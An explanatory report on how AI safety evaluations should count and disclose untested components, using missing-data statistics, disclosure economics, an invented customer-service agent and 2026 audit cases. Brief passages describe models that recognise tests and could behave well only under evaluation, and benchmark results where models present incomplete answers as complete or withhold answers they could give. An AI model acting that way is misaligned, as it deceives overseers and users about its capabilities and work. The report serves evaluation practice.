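# How AI safety evaluations should report what they could not assess

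## What a safety evaluation covers and how parts of it go unassessed

A safety evaluation of an AI system assesses what harm the system could do and whether the protections around it work. Evaluators test the system, read documents about it and sometimes interview the people who operate it. They make findings about particular parts and then reach an overall verdict, which somebody relies on when deciding whether to deploy the system. The verdict usually covers more than the evaluators managed to assess, because software crashes, time runs out, the developer declines to open some part of the system, or a test produces a result that nobody can interpret.

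Readers often learn little about what an evaluation left unassessed. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) reviewed outside assessments of the most capable AI systems as of December 2025 and found public reporting sparse and inconsistent. Reports often omitted details of method, and some companies did not name the evaluators they had used. A reader may be unable to tell whether part of a system passed or was never examined.

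People use the terms "verification" and "evaluation" loosely. Brundage and colleagues reserve "verification" for checking a specific claim, such as how much computing power a company used in training, and "evaluation" for measuring or analysing the properties of a system or of the organisation running it. A deployment decision generally needs both, so "evaluation" here includes checking claims.

### Who evaluates, and how findings become a verdict

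Developers test their own models, which they know better than any outsider does. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also test some models, as do independent research organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that outside assessment complements internal safety work but cannot replace it. It says outsiders bring independence and specialist skill, and can check the claims a company makes about itself.

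Regulation now covers some outside evaluation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories commit to using qualified independent evaluators, and an Illinois law that requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law. The paper also describes a newer arrangement, the embedded evaluator, who is an outsider working inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. METR ran the first pilot in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In November 2026, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*), but several researchers told NPR that the assessors'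 access fell well short of an employee's (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the procedure the institute was working towards for turning test results into a verdict. Evaluators first map a pathway to harm, such as the steps by which a novice might use a model to attack a computer network. They then identify the capability that would make the pathway feasible and decide in advance which test results would count as showing that capability. The tests include automatically graded question sets, tasks in which the model works with software tools, red teaming (experts probing the system by hand), and studies of whether people do better at a task with the model's help.

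Applying a threshold still takes judgement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. The verdict stood despite that disputed finding, but it might not have if a different finding had been in dispute, so a missing finding can matter as much as a bad one. UK AISI thought the science too young for independent tests to certify any system as safe. A favourable verdict is therefore a claim that the evidence gathered supports going ahead, and its strength depends on how much that evidence covers.

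### The system around the model

The model is the trained network that produces text, speech or actions. Customers use it only as part of a larger product. Brundage and colleagues list the other parts: standing instructions from the developer, filters on inputs and outputs, tools the model can operate, sources from which it retrieves documents, memory, limits on use, and monitoring that flags suspicious activity. A small change to any of these, such as connecting a new tool or relaxing a filter, can alter the risk even if the model stays the same.

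There is also usually more than one version to test. A company may run several snapshots of a model from different points in its training, variants for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. A sound finding about the flagship can be badly misleading about the rest. Good findings about separate parts do not guarantee that the whole system is safe. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still contribute to harm inside an agent that chains many tool calls together. Weak security can make the visible protections irrelevant, since a thief who copies the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) can run it without any filters.

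Company procedures belong on the list for the same reason. Examples in Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) include whether a company's monitors cover every deployment and how the company responds when it sees worrying behaviour. Evaluators cannot establish either of these by questioning the model.

A *component* is any part of an AI system, or of the organisation running it, that the evaluation has to reach a finding about. The verdict, not the test plan, determines which parts these are. If the verdict concerns the whole product and the product has a memory, memory is a component even if nobody thought to test it. A *gap* is a component, or part of one, for which the evaluation has no usable result.

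### Kinds of access

What an evaluator can find out depends heavily on what the developer opens up. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, use three standard terms:

- With black-box access, the evaluator can put queries to the model and read its outputs, but cannot look inside.
- With grey-box access, the evaluator can also see some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words.
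- With white-box access, the evaluator can examine all of the internals and can retrain the model to see how its behaviour changes.

These terms describe only access to the model. The same paper treats information about the model and the time allowed for testing separately, and an evaluator can have plenty of one and little of another. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. An evaluator with a model's complete weights cannot learn from them who reads the monitoring system's alerts.

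### Five ways to end up without a result

Some components go unassessed because nobody planned to assess them. Brundage and colleagues observe that it is easy to audit what is easiest to examine instead of what matters most to risk, and that outside assessments have focused on models, with comparatively little work on protective measures or safety culture. Sometimes the evaluator does not know that a component exists. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, gave NPR this as a reason for letting outsiders interview staff: "They tell you what you're missing." Omissions from the plan are the hardest gaps to notice afterwards because they leave no error log or correspondence.

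Evaluators plan other tests but do not run them, mostly for lack of time. UK AISI estimated that its light, automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and reporting, and that its most intensive tests, with full expert red teaming, took several weeks. An evaluator with five working days cannot run the most intensive tests. However, UK AISI intended to run the heavier tests only where lighter ones had found something surprising or worrying. A heavy test that nothing triggered is not *planned but not run* in the ordinary sense, because the plan allowed for skipping it. UK AISI called it an open scientific question whether the light tests were good enough to justify skipping the heavier ones.

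A test can also start but break down because the software crashes, the connection drops, or a cap on queries cuts off the sample before it is large enough to support a conclusion. A test that was *run but failed* often leaves partial results, which still count for the trials they cover. Only the remaining trials are unassessed. Charnock and colleagues note, in their paper on access for dangerous capability evaluations, that longer schedules let evaluators debug and re-run tests. A fault that would delay a two-month evaluation by a day may therefore never be fixed in a one-week evaluation.

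Another kind of gap is *access refused*, where the evaluator asked for access to a component and whoever controls it said no. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out terms that make such refusals visible. During six weeks on site, Transluce may request further access, OpenAI decides, and Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how that affected the conclusions. Without such terms, a refusal can go unreported. Developers have substantial influence over the scope of outside assessments, which is usually settled in confidential contracts. If a developer removes a component during negotiation, the finished report will look as if nobody had planned to assess it, so anyone classifying the gap needs to find out what happened before the plan was final.

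In the last kind, *run with a result that cannot be interpreted*, the test finishes and produces a score, but evaluators cannot tell what the score means. Suppose a model fails every task in a hacking test. It may lack the skill, it may have chosen not to use it, or the evaluators may have set it up badly. UK AISI admitted that it was a long way from getting as much out of a model as a determined user could. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, makes results even harder to interpret. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model with this ability and a capacity for deception could appear benign under test and behave differently once deployed. A dangerous model that recognised the test would produce the same spotless score as a safe one. Access to the model's written reasoning sometimes helps evaluators tell which explanation is right. When it doesn't, the component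 has a score but no usable result, and an inattentive reader will mistake the score for a pass.

The five reasons can overlap. For example, when a developer allows very little time for a test, "not run" is close to "refused". The reason is still worth recording, because a crash and a refusal may support quite different guesses about what the missing result would have been. Statisticians have a developed theory of how to make such inferences.

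### Results that exist but stay out of the public report

A withheld result differs from these gaps because the evaluator ran the test and understood the outcome, but the public cannot see it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for them. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI is more restrictive for models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce may not publish results on those models, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

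An evaluator can take account of a result that is withheld from the public, but not of one that doesn't exist. Public readers may see the same gap in both cases, so they need the evaluator to say which it is and whether it mattered. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on four large developers, did this in one sentence, stating that except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Evaluators have begun to negotiate for the right to make such statements. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that an essential part of its arrangement with OpenAI is the agreement that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work.

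### An invented example

The rest of this report uses an invented case. A software company has built a customer-service agent for an online retailer. The agent answers questions by text and telephone, looks up orders and issues refunds. Before the retailer releases it to customers, an outside evaluator examines ten components.

| Component | What the evaluator set out to check | What happened |
|---|---|---|
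| Language model | Harmful or deceptive answers | Passed |
| Standing instructions | Whether users can override them | Passed |
| Text chat | Resistance to written attacks | Passed |
| Input and output filters | Whether they block forbidden content | Passed |
| Order and refund tools | Unauthorised refunds or changes to orders | Passed |
| Document retrieval | Hostile instructions hidden in documents | Passed |
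| Hand-over to human staff | Whether urgent cases reach a person | Passed |
| Voice interface | Resistance to 1,000 spoken attacks | 820 trials finished; then no more, because the test software crashed |
| Persistent memory | Leaks or planted instructions carried between conversations | No test, for lack of time |
| Misuse monitoring | Whether the developer detects abuse of the agent | Developer refused access |

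The voice interface has usable results for 820 trials and no usable result for the other 180. Persistent memory, which carries information from one conversation to the next, has no results, and neither does the monitoring system. The table includes only the ten components the evaluator thought of, so it would have no row for an eleventh that everyone had overlooked.

The retailer now wants a verdict on the agent as a whole. It would be accurate to say that seven out of ten components passed, but readers could easily take that as a score of 70 per cent or as three failures, when the evaluator has no complete result for any of the other three. The evaluator can't call the agent safe without claiming knowledge it lacks about the agent's memory and monitoring, but refusing to draw any conclusion would discard seven good findings and most of an eighth.

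## Recording and counting components that were not assessed

Nobody tested the customer-service agent's memory, so marking it "pass" or "fail" would be false, and leaving the row blank would make readers guess what happened. Evaluators need more than these two labels, and six are enough for most evaluations.

| Label | When to use it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | The test finished and the result met the standard | Seven components |
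| Failed | The test finished and the result fell short | None |
| Not run | There was no test, because nobody planned one or because time ran out | Persistent memory |
| Run without a usable result | The test broke down, or produced a score that nobody can interpret | The last 180 voice trials |
| Access refused | The evaluator asked for access and did not get it | Misuse monitoring |
| Not applicable | The verdict does not need a finding on this item | None |

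"Not applicable" is the only label that removes an item from the count, so it is the easiest to abuse. It would be correct for the voice interface if the agent had no telephone line, but it is wrong for the monitoring system, because that system exists and the verdict depends on it, regardless of what the developer lets the evaluator see. If the plan allowed the evaluator to skip a heavy test, the component keeps the light test's label, with a note that nothing triggered the heavy one.

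One label per component is sometimes too coarse. The row for the interrupted voice test needs the number of trials planned, the number scored and the number without a result.

UK AISI builds similar distinctions into Inspect, its software for running evaluations. The *Scoring Policy* distinguishes between a verdict on the model, an error during scoring, and a scorer that finishes without reaching a verdict. It also has standard codes for whose output went wrong. If the tested model answers in the wrong format, Inspect's standard scorers mark the answer incorrect. If a second model grades the answer and its grade is unreadable, the sample goes unscored, because an unreadable grade is not evidence about the tested model.

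### How gaps disappear from the results

UK AISI gives an example with four test items. The model gets one right and one wrong, the scoring of the third crashes, and the grade for the fourth is unreadable. Inspect reports an accuracy of one half, because only two items count. If the third item had crashed while the model was still working, and the evaluator had chosen to score the attempt as incorrect, accuracy would be one third. Both figures are defensible, but a reader can't interpret either without knowing how many items it counts.

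Evaluation reports most often obscure what they could not assess by leaving unscored trials out of the denominator. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, omits an attempt from the pass rate if no re-run produces a valid grade. Each model should have 180 attempts, but one model's published rate does not match any whole number of passes out of 180, so it must be based on fewer attempts. The leaderboard does not show how many. The excluded share can be large. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), an analysis of the benchmark Terminal-Bench, discloses that it filtered out roughly 27 per cent of trials because of infrastructure failures before it broke down how agents succeed and fail.

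Lost trials also tend to cluster. In *AOS-Bench* (2026), which tests how agents manage changing workloads, 36 of 1,345 trials (just under 3 per cent) stopped before grading. Of these, 31 came from a single heavy-workload setting, where they made up nearly 5 per cent of trials. Two of the 36 stopped because the model refused to continue, which arguably reflects the model's behaviour rather than a fault in the test.

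Other evaluators count a missing result as a failure. *SpatialBench* (2025), which tests agents on biological data, does this with crashed runs and calls it conservative because it penalises models that crash. That is fair when a benchmark ranks useful skills. In a test of dangerous skills it has the opposite effect, because a crash recorded as a failed hacking attempt makes the model look less capable and therefore safer. Likewise, if the test software logged the customer-service agent's 180 missing voice trials as failed attacks, the agent would get 180 unearned passes. Evaluators who are unsure what a missing result would have been can calculate worst-case bounds, the lowest and highest values the score could take, instead of choosing one assumption.

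Gaps are harder to notice when scores are averaged. Suppose an evaluator runs a test item twice, and the model gets it right in one run but the other run yields no grade. By default, Inspect averages the two runs to a perfect score and counts one scored item and no unscored items. The individual records still show that a grade is missing, which is a good reason to keep them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, tells outside evaluators in its *Best Practice* guidance to keep full logs, including those of any model used as a judge. It also asks them to state what they left out of scope, document any problems they find and consider whether to re-run the affected tests.

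The best remedy for a crash is usually another run, if the evaluator sets the rules for reruns beforehand. *Async-RBench* (2026) repeats an attempt only when a documented fault made it impossible to score, keeps the same settings and never picks the best of several valid attempts. It never counts a missing score as zero, and it reports the number of tasks and runs behind any incomplete average. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) goes further and tabulates reruns, unmeasured runs and excluded runs for each configuration it tested. Reruns can still bias a result. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* warns that if certain inputs trigger a bug, the model gets extra attempts at those inputs, and it advises evaluators to check whether retried items score differently from the rest.

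### Seven out of seven, or seven out of ten

The evaluator of the customer-service agent could truthfully write "7 of 7 components passed", since every component with a complete result did pass, but most readers would think nothing was left to check. "7 of 10 passed" is better, but readers could take it to mean that three failed. "7 of 10 passed, 3 without a full result" is slightly longer and avoids both misreadings.

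*Coverage* is the share of the planned assessment that produced usable results. The figure means little unless the evaluator states what they counted. In the example, coverage is 70 per cent of components, counting only those with full results, and 82 per cent of trials within the voice test. It would be a mistake to add these to get "7.82 components out of 10", because 820 successful runs of the test software do not amount to 82 per cent of a finding about voice.

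### A missing answer in a survey of sixteen people

One of the more closely examined safety arguments of 2026 contained a miscounted gap. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Most of Anthropic's automated tests could no longer rule out the relevant capability, because the model scored too well on them. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, which asked whether there was a more than 50 per cent chance that better tooling could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. The *Risk Report* stated that none of the participants believed the model met this threshold.

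At first, according to Anthropic's system card for the model, 11 people thought such a replacement unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought it already possible. Anthropic contacted the five who thought it likely or already possible, and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) found a problem with that summary. Anthropic had told METR that one of the five never directly answered the survey question and "was clearly answering something different". Anthropic may have been right about that, but it had still counted the missing answer as a no.

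| Stage | Threshold not met | Threshold met | No direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| Anthropic's summary after follow-up | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| METR's corrected tally | 15 | 0 | 1 |

The miscount has a small numerical effect. If the missing answer had been yes, the result would have been one yes out of 16, and Anthropic had said it would expect many yes answers for a model that had reached the threshold. METR rated the miscount a "significant issue", its grade for problems that create meaningful uncertainty about a claim without changing the report's key conclusion.

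METR had larger objections to the survey. The lowest probability staff could choose was "unlikely", defined as below 50 per cent, so 16 sincere answers of "unlikely" would have been compatible with any risk from zero to nearly 50 per cent. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk, which could have pushed the tally in one direction, although METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. The survey's title and wording suggested that its purpose was to rule the capability out. METR's own experiments on developer productivity also made it doubt that people can judge such things accurately. Apart from the survey, METR thought that AI could speed up research dangerously before fully automating it, a possibility the argument had left out.

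METR concluded that the evidence in the *Risk Report* was inadequate and that it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion based on that evidence alone. It still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own evaluations of the model and the absence of credible reports that the model had automated any key field during months of public use.

METR published two versions of the review, one of the original *Risk Report* and one that assumed Anthropic would make the corrections it had promised. The second version drops the complaint about the miscount and finds no remaining fault in how Anthropic presented its evidence. It still calls the evidence inadequate. Correct counting had fixed the description of the survey but could not make the survey more informative. (Anthropic held a right to veto publication during this pilot, and the reviews appeared without redactions.)

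METR could express both agreement and criticism because it separately rated the quality of the reasoning, the adequacy of the information and its own agreement with each claim. A single pass-or-fail rating would have left out one or the other.

### When an evaluator should decline to give a score

In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, Zhu and Chang (2026) turn this kind of separation into a fixed procedure for systems whose own behaviour determines what evaluators can observe. For instance, if the customer-service agent never issued a refund during testing, the records would contain no evidence about its refund tool, however many conversations the evaluator ran.

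Their test case is a simulated decision-making system with 24 components, which they ran at three levels of demand. This gives 72 combinations, or units. They planted faults in the components and asked whether an evaluator who saw only aggregate records would notice. The records for each unit came in 15 batches, and a unit had to pass two gates before it could receive a score:

1. The evaluator checks records from the system without any planted fault. At least 14 of the 15 batches must reach a minimum support count of 12, a measure of how much relevant evidence they contain. If they don't, the outcome is "reference abstain", meaning that there is no sound baseline.
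2. The evaluator pairs each baseline batch with its counterpart from the system under test. Both halves of a pair must reach the minimum, in at least 14 of the 15 pairs. If they don't, the outcome is "runtime abstain", meaning that a baseline exists but a fair comparison does not.
3. Only then does the evaluator record "detected" or "not detected".

The pairing in the second step matters because each side can have 14 good batches and still leave only 13 good pairs, if a different batch is weak on each side.

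The first gate admitted 55 of the 72 units and the second admitted 54 of those 55, so 18 units, a quarter of those planned, received no score. Four of the 24 components had no admitted unit at any level of demand. Zhu and Chang treat the 18 abstentions as results. They recommend publishing the number of cases scheduled, admitted by each gate, and scored, along with the rule that connects these counts. For the customer-service agent, the equivalent would be ten components planned, nine open to the evaluator, eight tested and seven with full results. This sequence shows readers where each component dropped out.

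Zhu and Chang keep a ledger instead of giving an overall pass or fail. It has separate entries for whether the experiment ran as planned, how often the method raised false alarms, how much it covered, and whether each hypothesis held, so a good result in one entry cannot offset a bad result in another. The false-alarm entry also shows how to report a zero. The method raised no false alarms on the 20 components it could assess, but a true rate as high as 13.9 per cent would still produce none one time in twenty. That rate is below the 20 per cent tolerance Zhu and Chang had set in advance, so they recorded the criterion as met, without claiming that false alarms never happen.

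The "refresh" in Zhu and Chang's title concerns baselines that go out of date. A separate detector raised an alarm on 29 of 45 fault-free batches, which looks like a false-alarm rate of 64 per cent. At the three levels of demand, it raised alarms on 15 of 15, 0 of 15 and 14 of 15 batches, and its baseline came from the level with no alarms. The detector was responding to a change in demand, which the pooled figure concealed. Zhu and Chang respond to such an alarm by recomputing the baseline, though their experiment did not test whether this would fix an outdated one.

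### Weighting coverage by use

A count of components treats a rarely used feature and a heavily used one alike. Zhu and Chang's experiment gives some reason to look at use as well. They compared two ways of measuring the size of a planted fault. One was the share of a component's internal settings that the fault altered. The other was the share of the component's normal traffic that passed through the altered settings:

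affected traffic = normal activity in the altered settings ÷ normal activity in the whole component

Traffic was the better predictor of whether the evaluator would detect the fault. The difference in predictive accuracy, measured on a logarithmic scale, was 0.1264 nats per observation (95 per cent interval 0.0593 to 0.1918), which means the traffic model assigned about 13 per cent more probability to the actual outcomes on average. When faults touched about 15 per cent of a component's traffic, the method detected none of them in the 54 admitted units. When faults touched about 95 per cent, it detected them in all 54, for both of Zhu and Chang's ways of selecting the settings to alter.

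This evidence concerns when faults become visible and comes from one simulator. The comparison covers only units that had passed both gates, and the uncertainty estimates rest on about 20 components. Zhu and Chang say nobody should transfer their thresholds mechanically to another system. Still, the result suggests that an evaluator who exercised much of a component's code, but little of what customers do with it, may have learned less than the coverage figure implies.

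For the customer-service agent, a natural measure of coverage is the share of conversations that involve only fully assessed components. If the unassessed monitoring system is supposed to watch every conversation, coverage is 70 per cent by component but zero by conversation. The second figure is too harsh to report alone, since a conversation can be safe even if nobody has checked the monitoring, but it shows the retailer that one of the three gaps affects the whole product.

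A single row can cover a large amount of use. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a disclosure by Anthropic that filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people used those platforms, for around 133 million exchanges, but the platforms might take up only one line on a list of the places where people use the models.

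Traffic is a poor guide to severity, however. A fault in a seldom-used refund function could cost the retailer more than many clumsy answers in text chat. Zhu and Chang also warn that abstentions may concentrate on components with little traffic, so that failures affecting small groups of users repeatedly go unexamined. Weighting by traffic alone would make those gaps look negligible. It is safer to publish the plain count first, then the share of use, and to name separately any unassessed component whose failure could do serious harm. Evaluators should choose the weights before seeing the results, because otherwise they could too easily find a weighting that makes the gaps look unimportant.

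### Automated summaries that leave out the gaps

AI systems now help to check evaluation results. Anthropic used Claude to compare results across its research tests for Opus 4.6 and found grading and validation failures that could have affected scores. But an AI system that summarises results may also make an incomplete record look complete. *Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) measures that failure in business settings where a system has access to only some of the relevant documents.

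The benchmark has 72 tasks, 24 each on reviewing a business deal, auditing compliance and responding to a security incident. Each task comes with six invented documents, one of which contains material that could change the answer. In 58 tasks the system doesn't have permission to read evidence it needs, and in the other 14 it can see everything it needs. Because Tallam generated the documents, the right answer is known both for the full set and for the documents the system may read.

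In one task, the system must say whether a company should go ahead with a transaction. The documents it can read support proceeding with caution, but a restricted annex reveals an uninsured liability that should block the transaction. One readable document states that restricted material has been excluded, so the system should report that it cannot give a recommendation without the annex.

Tallam scores four things separately: whether the answer is correct given what the system is allowed to see, whether the system recognises that its evidence is incomplete, how well it describes what is missing, and how often it makes the central error of giving an answer that appears complete without correctly reporting the gap. The last score, the unsafe completeness rate, is the share of tasks with incomplete evidence in which this error occurs.

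| Constructed behaviour | Unsafe completeness rate | Answer correctness | Quality of gap report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from visible documents and never mentions gaps | 1.000 | 0.583–0.667 | 0.125–0.292 |
| Always answers, with a warning when evidence is missing | 0.000 | 0.583–0.667 | 0.833–0.867 |
| Withholds the answer where policy requires it, and reports the gap in full | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

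The ranges cover the three groups of tasks. Tallam constructed these behaviours as baselines, so the scores of 1.000 and 0.000 follow from their design and don't measure how often real systems hide gaps. The useful comparison is between the first two rows, whose answers are equally correct. A benchmark that scored only answers would give them the same score.

Tallam's preliminary runs with real models gave less extreme results. On the business-deal tasks, Claude Haiku presented incomplete answers as complete in 28.6 per cent of the incomplete cases and GPT-4o in 4.8 per cent, while the other three models never did. None of the five did so on the compliance tasks. On the security tasks, where Tallam tested only the three Claude models, Haiku made the opposite mistake and withheld 21.4 per cent of the answers it could have given in part. The models on the first two groups of tasks ran through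 different software, so comparisons between them are uncertain. A system could also learn the benchmark's templates without learning to recognise gaps in general.

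## What the reason for a gap tells the reader

The reason for a gap helps readers judge what the missing result might have been. Readers have reason to think a missing result would have been worse than the rest if the developer tested a component privately and then denied the evaluator access to it, but not if a power cut ended the test. Building on Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), statisticians classify gaps by whether the reason for them is related to the missing values.

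### Rubin's classes

For each planned trial, let Y be the result (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure). Let X be whatever the evaluator records even when a trial doesn't finish, such as the length of the task. Let M be 1 if the evaluator has the result and 0 if it is missing. The classes differ in what makes a result more or less likely to go missing:

- *Missing completely at random*: P(M = 0 | X, Y) = P(M = 0). Neither the record nor the result makes any difference.
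- *Missing at random*: P(M = 0 | X, Y) = P(M = 0 | X). The record may make a difference, but among trials with the same record, passes and failures are equally likely to go missing.
- *Missing not at random*: P(M = 0 | X, Y) depends on Y even among trials with the same X.

If a server failure deletes 200 of 1,000 trials regardless of their content, the results are missing completely at random. The pass rate among the other 800 is still an unbiased estimate, but its margin of error is about 12 per cent larger.

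When time-outs depend only on recorded task length, results are missing at random, and the evaluator has to correct the pass rate. Suppose a test has 500 short tasks and 500 long ones. All the short tasks finish and 475 pass (95 per cent), but only 200 long tasks finish, of which 160 pass (80 per cent). The pass rate among finished tasks is 635 out of 700, or 91 per cent, which is too high because most of the long tasks are missing. Since length alone determines the time-outs, the missing long tasks would have passed at about the same rate as the finished ones. Weighting short and long tasks equally, as in the full test, lowers the estimate to 87.5 per cent.

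Results are missing not at random when a developer withholds the components it knows to be weak. If two components out of ten are weak and the developer withholds both, the evaluator finds that eight out of eight pass. The evaluator cannot learn about the other two by reweighting the eight. It can estimate their quality only by assuming something about how the developer chose what to withhold, and the estimate is only as reliable as that assumption.

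Rubin worked out when an analyst can leave the cause of the gaps out of the calculation. For Bayesian methods, and others that use only the likelihood of the observed data, it is enough that the data are missing at random and that the quantities governing the gaps are distinct from those the analyst wants to estimate. Methods that rely on how an estimate would vary over repeated samples need the data to be both missing at random and "observed at random". *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) points out that those two requirements together amount to what statisticians now call missing completely at random, a term that Rubin's paper did not use.

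Seaman and colleagues also warn that practitioners may take "ignorable" to mean they can forget that data are missing. In the time-out example, the evaluator can ignore why long tasks time out, but still has to adjust for task length.

Reweighting works only if some trials of every kind finished. In the customer-service agent's voice test, the software crashed after 820 of 1,000 spoken attacks. If the evaluator shuffled the attacks beforehand, the 820 probably represent the other 180 well. If the attacks ran from easiest to hardest, there are no results for the hardest ones to reweight. If one of the attacks caused the crash, the gap may even depend on the result.

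"Missing at random" is also ambiguous in a way that affects anyone who relies on evaluations repeatedly. Rubin's definition concerns only the gaps that occurred, whereas most later authors apply the term to every pattern of gaps that could have occurred. For example, a developer might have a policy of hiding any weak component but have none this time, so the evaluator sees everything. This evaluation meets Rubin's definition because nothing is missing, but it fails the broader one because the same policy would have hidden a bad result. A customer reading this one evaluation can accept Rubin's definition, but a regulator deciding whether to trust the arrangement for years needs the broader one.

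### Why the observed results cannot settle the matter

Suppose an evaluator plans 100 trials and gets 80 results, with 76 passes and four failures. Here are two accounts of the other 20.

| | Gaps unrelated to results | Failures more likely to go missing |
|---|---|---|
| Observed passes and failures | 76 and 4 | 76 and 4 |
| Missing passes and failures | 19 and 1 | 8 and 12 |
| Chance that a pass goes missing | 20% | 9.5% |
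| Chance that a failure goes missing | 20% | 75% |
| Pass rate over all 100 trials | 95% | 84% |

Both accounts fit the 80 results perfectly, so analysing those results cannot show which is right. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) showed in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* that this problem is general. For any model in which the gaps depend on the missing values, there is another in which they do not, and it fits the observed data equally well. The two models make different predictions about the missing values, and nobody can check those predictions.

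Analysts who suspect that data are missing not at random therefore have to make an assumption about the missing values. *Nonignorable missing data*, a section of Stef van Buuren's statistics textbook, gives an example with blood pressure readings, 12.2 per cent of which are missing. It supposes that readings of 100 make up 1.5 per cent of the observed values and 5.8 per cent of the missing ones. Bayes' rule then gives a 35 per cent chance that a reading of 100 is missing, nearly three times the average. That result depends on the 5.8 per cent, which is an assumption about readings that nobody has.

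Evidence from outside the results can still help show whether the lost trials differ from the rest. A server log may show that an outage hit every test running at the time, regardless of content. The evaluator can also re-run a random sample of the lost trials and compare the results with those of the completed trials. If the developer has refused access, the evaluator can't re-run anything and has to consider why the developer might have refused.

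### Refusal as a choice

Suppose that 10 per cent of components like the agent's monitoring system are flawed, and that developers refuse access to 60 per cent of the flawed ones and 20 per cent of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 such components, 100 are flawed and developers refuse access to 60 of them. The other 900 are sound and developers refuse access to 180. That makes 240 refusals, of which 60 conceal a flaw, so a refusal raises the chance of a flaw from 10 to 25 per cent:

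P(flawed | refused) = (0.6 × 0.1) ÷ (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.25

Granting access is mildly reassuring for the same reason. The chance of a flaw falls to 40 out of 760, or about 5 per cent, before the evaluator has run any tests.

These figures are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. The next table keeps the share of flawed components at 10 per cent and varies the refusal rates.

| Flawed components refused | Sound components refused | Chance of a flaw after a refusal |
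|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 57% |
| 60% | 20% | 25% |
| 60% | 55% | 11% |
| 60% | 60% | 10% |
| 100% | 100% | 10% |
| 20% | 60% | 4% |

Readers learn nothing about a component from a refusal when developers refuse access to flawed and sound components equally often. For example, a company that never admits outsiders would have refused whatever the state of its monitoring. In the last row, a refusal is reassuring because developers refuse access to sound components more often, as they might if they guarded their best technology most closely.

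How much a refusal changes the odds of a flaw depends only on the ratio between the two refusal rates. In the original example the ratio is 3, so a refusal triples the odds, from 1:9 to 1:3. The resulting chance of a flaw also depends on how likely the flaw was before the refusal. With a ratio of 3, a 1 per cent chance rises to only about 3 per cent, but a 40 per cent chance rises to 67 per cent.

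Industry custom can change how suspicious it is for a developer to refuse access. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes that key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations. If developers with sound systems come to grant access routinely, a refusal will be more suspicious than it was when few developers did. Financial auditors likewise treat a limit imposed by the client as a possible warning about the client.

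### The argument that silence means the worst

If developers refused access only to flawed components, every refusal would reveal a flaw. Two economists showed in 1981 that self-interest can produce this result even when no law requires disclosure. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller offering closed boxes that could each hold from zero to 100 apples. The seller may stay silent or state a minimum number of apples, but may not lie. Buyers who hear "at least six" conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, they conclude that a box is empty if the seller says nothing about it.

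Economists call this process *unravelling*. Suppose that the agent's monitoring system would earn a grade from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), with each equally likely, and that the developer knows the grade. If readers assume that a silent developer is average, they will estimate its grade as 3, so developers with a 4 or 5 disclose. The remaining silent developers have grades from 1 to 3, with an average of 2, so those with a 3 disclose. The average then falls to 1.5, and those with a 2 disclose. Only developers with a 1 have nothing to gain by disclosing, so readers can infer that a silent developer has the lowest grade.

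The argument depends on several premises, and AI evaluations satisfy them only in part:

1. The seller may be vague but never false. A developer is under a similar constraint if it faces penalties for misleading customers.
2. Buyers can check what the seller tells them at no cost. Anyone can count apples, but checking a claim about a monitoring system takes an expert with access.
3. Disclosure costs the seller nothing. Opening up a monitoring system takes staff time and may expose secrets.
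4. The seller knows the quality, and buyers know that the seller knows. A developer may never have measured how much abuse its monitoring catches.
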